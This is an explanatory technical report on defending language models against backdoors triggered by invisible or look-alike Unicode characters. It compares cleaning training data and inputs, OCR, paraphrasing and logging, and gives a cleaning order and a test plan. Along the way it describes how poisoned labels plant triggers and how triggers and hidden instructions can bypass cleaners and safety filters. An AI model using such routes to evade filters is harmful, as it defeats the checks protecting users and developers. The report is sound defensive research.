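Developers can clean the training text, the model's inputs, or both. Cleaning the training text can stop a model from learning a trigger, while cleaning inputs only keeps the trigger from reaching a model that may already have learned it. Removing invisible characters and look-alike letters from English text has little downside, but researchers have mostly tested this on models without backdoors.

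### Four cases

The earlier training set has 10,000 clean film reviews and 100 poisoned ones (negative reviews labelled positive). Suppose the trigger is a zero-width space in "movie", the tokenizer passes it to the model, and the developer's cleaning program deletes it.

| Training text | Inputs at use | Does the model learn the trigger? | Can the backdoor fire? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
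| Raw | Raw | Yes | Yes | The whole backdoor |
| Cleaned | Raw | No | No | 100 wrong labels, and errors on altered inputs |
| Raw | Cleaned | Yes | Only if an input skips the cleaner | A backdoor in the weights |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | No | No | 100 wrong labels |

Cleaning only the training text turns the poisoned examples into ordinary negative reviews with the wrong label. About 1% of all labels are then wrong, which may make the model slightly less accurate. A zero-width space in an input can still cause errors, as it can in a model trained on unpoisoned data.

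Deleting a trigger leaves the attacker's wrong label in place, and these labels do more harm when there are more of them. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, every training text had a poisoned copy, so deleting the invisible trigger would leave many texts in the dataset twice, once with the correct label and once with the attacker's. If ordinary examples rarely contain the suspicious character, discarding the examples that do is therefore better than deleting only the character. A developer can also search the cleaned data for identical texts with different labels, which are a sign of poisoning or careless labelling.

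Sanitizing a chatbot's training data removes the trigger but leaves the text the attacker wants the model to produce. If a poisoned document makes a false claim about a company, the claim stays in the data after the trigger is deleted, and the model may learn it like any other text.

Cleaning only the inputs works as long as every input passes through the cleaner. The backdoor can be triggered again if the developer adds a route that skips the cleaner or gives the model to someone who doesn't clean inputs. Attackers can choose their route, so cleaning 99.9% of inputs may do little to stop them.

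Cleaning both the training data and the model's inputs is safest, provided the cleaner removes the trigger completely. If it only changes the trigger, as NFKC does with half-width Japanese full stops, the backdoor could still work. Applying NFKC only to the inputs would probably break that backdoor, because the model would have learned the half-width version.

### Downloaded models

Someone who downloads a finished model can only clean its inputs or search its weights for a trigger. Khilar tested the weight search only on visible phrases.

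Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, tested input cleaning against a backdoor trained into the model and triggered by look-alike letters. They used the Rickrolling attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The triggers were an Odia letter and an Armenian letter that both look like an o. Their program replaced look-alikes with Latin letters, then translated some words or swapped them for synonyms, and finally made small random spelling changes. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for both triggers.

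The three steps ran together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the first, replacing the letter. That step alone should still be enough, because it turns the prompt into ordinary English. The other steps matter for triggers made of ordinary letters. For a different backdoor, triggered by the words "latte coffee", the program cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 28%.

*Trigger without Trace* repeated the test with settings that allowed the program to swap every word. The look-alike backdoor again fell to 0%, but a backdoor triggered by sentence structure still worked 35% of the time. Pictures generated from clean prompts also matched those prompts much less well. Chew and colleagues had reported little harm, but they measured it with FID, which doesn't check whether pictures match the prompt. Most of the harm probably came from swapping words, since the look-alike step doesn't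 change an all-English prompt.

Struppek and colleagues, who designed the Rickrolling attack, agree that a program could find look-alike triggers by scanning for non-Latin characters. They expect this to fail for other triggers, such as emoji and acronyms.

### When raw training text helps

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, October 2026) appears to be evidence against cleaning training text. Mady, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to tell AI-written text from human writing. They normalized the training text, the test text, both or neither, with a program that replaced look-alikes and deleted all format characters. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that their simpler design detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

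| Training text | Test text | AI-written texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% |

Nearly all the differences came from texts with look-alike letters or zero-width spaces. The classifier trained on normalized text detected only 11.05% of raw texts with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%, and normalizing the test text as well raised both to 96.98%.

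Training on raw text helped because the dataset contained several altered copies of each document, all with correct labels. Normalization turned many of these back into exact copies of the original, and deduplication then removed the duplicates. This removed 35.4% of the texts in a sample of 1,892, including the examples that trained the classifier to ignore the alterations.

The finding concerns evasion, where someone alters a text to fool a model that nobody poisoned. Altered examples with correct labels teach a model to ignore the alteration, but poisoned examples carry the attacker's label, so training on them plants the backdoor. A developer with untrusted data can clean it first and then add altered copies with correct labels. If cleaning missed some of the poison, copies containing the trigger character would also weaken the backdoor by acting as counterexamples.

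It is unclear how much such copies help. When the test text was normalized, training on raw text beat training on normalized text by two percentage points in the table. That difference could be chance, because three training runs of one of Mady and colleagues' designs differed by up to 10.7 points. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) added 761 examples altered with typos, look-alikes, zero-width spaces and capitals to the training data of a model that chooses between listed options. Before this training, other kinds of Unicode edits made the model lose about 35% of its correct answers, and the added examples reduced that loss by only 3.7 points.

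### What cleaning repairs and damages

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured the effect of cleaning alone, using nine detectors of AI-written text. Their program deleted zero-width characters, replaced 47 look-alike characters and applied NFKC. It restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters byte for byte. The rest differed from the originals only because NFKC had changed other characters. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written documents with zero-width characters as AI-written before cleaning, and 1.0% afterwards.

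They also tried replacing their short list of look-alikes with the Unicode Consortium's full one.

| Result | 47 look-alikes | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted letters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Clean documents changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more clean human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The short list is safer for ordinary text but weaker against a backdoor, since an attacker needs only one look-alike letter missing from it. For example, it covered the Greek look-alike of capital I but not the Cyrillic one. Applying the full list only to words that mix alphabets would avoid much of the damage to ordinary text.

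Khan and P's experiments show that a cleaner can miss characters its designers didn't consider. They wrote a narrow cleaner that removed zero-width spaces, Cyrillic look-alikes and some suspicious phrases. A broader one also applied NFKC normalization, removed all format and control characters, and handled variation selectors, Greek letters and accents that had been added to the text. They tested both on 12 Unicode edits that the narrow cleaner's rules were not based on. The model lost 34.9% of its correct answers without cleaning, 23.7% with the narrow cleaner and 1.5% with the broad one. Neither cleaner reduced accuracy on clean text. The broad cleaner would probably do worse on new edits, because Khan and P knew the list of test edits when they wrote it.

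*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested cleaning in retrieval systems, which search a collection of web pages and pass the results to a language model. Models followed instructions hidden with zero-width characters 23.2% of the time. Normalizing the pages before adding them to the collection cut this to 7.8% and added about 5 milliseconds (less than 0.5%) to each query. Cleaning the HTML without normalizing the characters had almost no effect (23.0%). Doing both slightly worsened search rankings and reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. Guo and Wei don't report how much of this loss came from normalization.

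None of these three studies planted a backdoor. Shill and Nandi's exact restorations still apply to backdoors, because text that matches the original byte for byte can't contain the trigger. The partial improvements are harder to transfer, because a cleaner that removes most hidden characters may leave too few to spell out an instruction, but a single remaining character may be enough to trigger a backdoor.

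### Rewriting the whole text

Paraphrasing can remove characters that sanitization rules don't cover, and it removed all the document marks that Li and colleagues tested. Random typos left every invisible mark detectable. Small random edits are therefore a poor defence against invisible characters, since most of them change other parts of the text.

Rewriting has also been only partly effective against subtler triggers. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) describes a test in which ten language models rewrote poisoned code, with 100 examples for each attack. The models often disrupted more than 95% of simple triggers, such as inserted code that does nothing. When the trigger was an equivalent way of writing the same code, the best model disrupted only 48.17%. Larger models were not consistently better.

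Rewriting each input takes an extra model call and may change names, figures or quotations that the user needs. It suits search queries better than contracts or source code.

### Reading the text from a picture

Another defence is to render the text as an image and read it back with OCR. Two texts that look the same should then produce the same characters. *Bad Characters* tested this on an English-French translation model. The defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, directional controls or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. But it lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the OCR program misread some ordinary words.

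Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, defeated the OCR defence with small visible accents. They searched for accents that would make an OCR program misread a text, then tested them on IBM's toxicity detector with OCR in front of it. Adding up to five accents per text cut the detector's accuracy from 87.6% to 31.8%. People in a survey of 200 still judged most of the sentences correctly.

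Neither experiment involved a backdoor. OCR should remove a zero-width space, but a good OCR program will copy a misspelling. The OCR program is also another model that someone could have poisoned, as Conti and colleagues showed.

### Logging, rejection and consistent handling

A cleaner that deletes a trigger without recording it also destroys evidence of an attack. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version and recording every character that changed. If the same invisible character appears in the log inside words from several senders, the model's owner can test it on an isolated copy of the model and on a clean model.

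Rejecting text is safer than repairing it when the character has no legitimate use, or when deleting it could leave a working trigger behind, as with a directional override. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends banning invisible and control characters in high-risk settings unless they appear as visible escape codes. Sarabamoun's *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* recommends a list of permitted spaces and control characters, and a warning for words that mix scripts. These restrictions mainly burden people whose languages need the characters, so a rule that suits a command line could be unacceptable in a public chatbot.

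Safety filters also need to handle characters the same way as the model they protect. If a filter uses BERT's tokenizer, which deletes zero-width spaces, and the main model uses a byte-level tokenizer, which keeps them, the filter checks a harmless sentence while the model receives the trigger. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing the two tokenizers for such differences. Cleaning the text once and giving the result to both the filter and the model avoids many of these mismatches.

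The table compares the evidence for each defence, including Long and colleagues' earlier test of paraphrasing.

| Defence | Tested on a learned backdoor in these studies? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing look-alikes, with other rewording | Yes, in an image generator | Attack success fell from 100% to 0% |
| Paraphrasing questions | Yes, with grammatical errors as the trigger | Attack success fell from 6.59% to 0.10% |
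| Rewriting code | Partly, by checking whether triggers survived | Worked on simple triggers, much less on subtle ones |
| Deleting invisible characters from inputs | No | Restored 97% of altered documents exactly |
| OCR | No | Stopped invisible edits, failed against added accents |
| Logging, rejection and matching tokenizers | No | Only recommended |

### Text that bypasses the cleaner

Sanitizing only what users type into the chat box doesn't protect a model that also receives files, search results and the output of other programs. Li and colleagues asked three public chatbots to repeat 130 invisible characters, both typed and in a text file, and found that the route can matter. DeepSeek reproduced all of them both ways. Le Chat reproduced all the typed ones but returned visible escape codes for those in the file. ChatGPT reproduced 32 typed characters and 33 from the file. The test doesn't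 show whether ChatGPT lost the others before or after the model processed them.

Tools can also create characters that were not in the user's message. If a model runs a program that converts escape codes, the output may contain a real zero-width space, so the sanitizer has to process that output too. Code blocks can also let triggers through because developers may exempt them from normalization. Of the attacks that still succeeded against Guo and Wei's defences, 31% used zero-width characters or look-alikes in code.

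A cleaner that runs before text is decoded can miss characters hidden by the encoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an input scanner for AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught look-alikes, zero-width characters and HTML escape codes, but missed instructions in URL encoding and Base64 (which represents data as ordinary letters and digits). The paper recommends decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the result each time, but does not test text with several layers of encoding.

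A filter can also be too narrow. *Reverse CAPTCHA* recommends targeting the patterns that encode hidden messages, to avoid breaking emoji and Indic scripts. Such a filter would miss a single zero-width space, which could still be a trigger.

Misspellings also get past any cleaner that relies on Unicode rules. In Shill and Nandi's test, misspelled documents were no closer to the originals after cleaning, so only correcting the spelling or rewriting the text can help.

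### An order of operations

An engineer can clean text in this order:

1. Save the original.
2. Convert escape codes to characters until nothing changes. For example, `&amp;#8203;` first becomes `&#8203;` and then a zero-width space. Use a temporary copy for text about programming, which may need its escape codes.
3. Hold text with directional overrides for review, and reject characters that the application never needs.
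4. Delete invisible characters that the surrounding script or emoji doesn't need. Do this before checking for mixed alphabets, because a program that treats a zero-width space as a word break could miss a mixed word.
5. Apply NFC to all the text and NFKC to styled letters in ordinary words. Then repair words that contain look-alikes.
6. Correct spelling if the application can tolerate some wrong corrections.
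7. Compare the result with the original and log the differences.
8. Give the same cleaned text to the safety filter, the search index and the model.

The same steps work for training text, but examples with suspicious characters should go to a reviewer or be discarded. Deduplication should come after cleaning and after a search for identical texts with different labels. Otherwise, it could delete the correct copy and keep the poisoned one.

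To test the cleaner, a tester can start with "The movie was good" and make one altered version for each control character, format character and variation selector, about 500 in all. The tester then adds versions with look-alikes, styled letters and accents, including some that the cleaner's rules don't mention. Every version goes through each route into the system, such as the chat box, a file, a web page and a tool's output, and the tester records the token IDs just before they enter the model. A version passes if its token IDs match those of the clean sentence or if the system rejects it.

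A second set of texts checks for damage. It should include Persian words with non-joiners, Russian quotations, flag emoji, formulas, product names and source code, all of which should keep their meaning after cleaning. "Moive" belongs in the first set even if the system has no spelling corrector, so that the failure appears in the results. The engineer should repeat both tests whenever the tokenizer, the cleaner or a route into the system changes.
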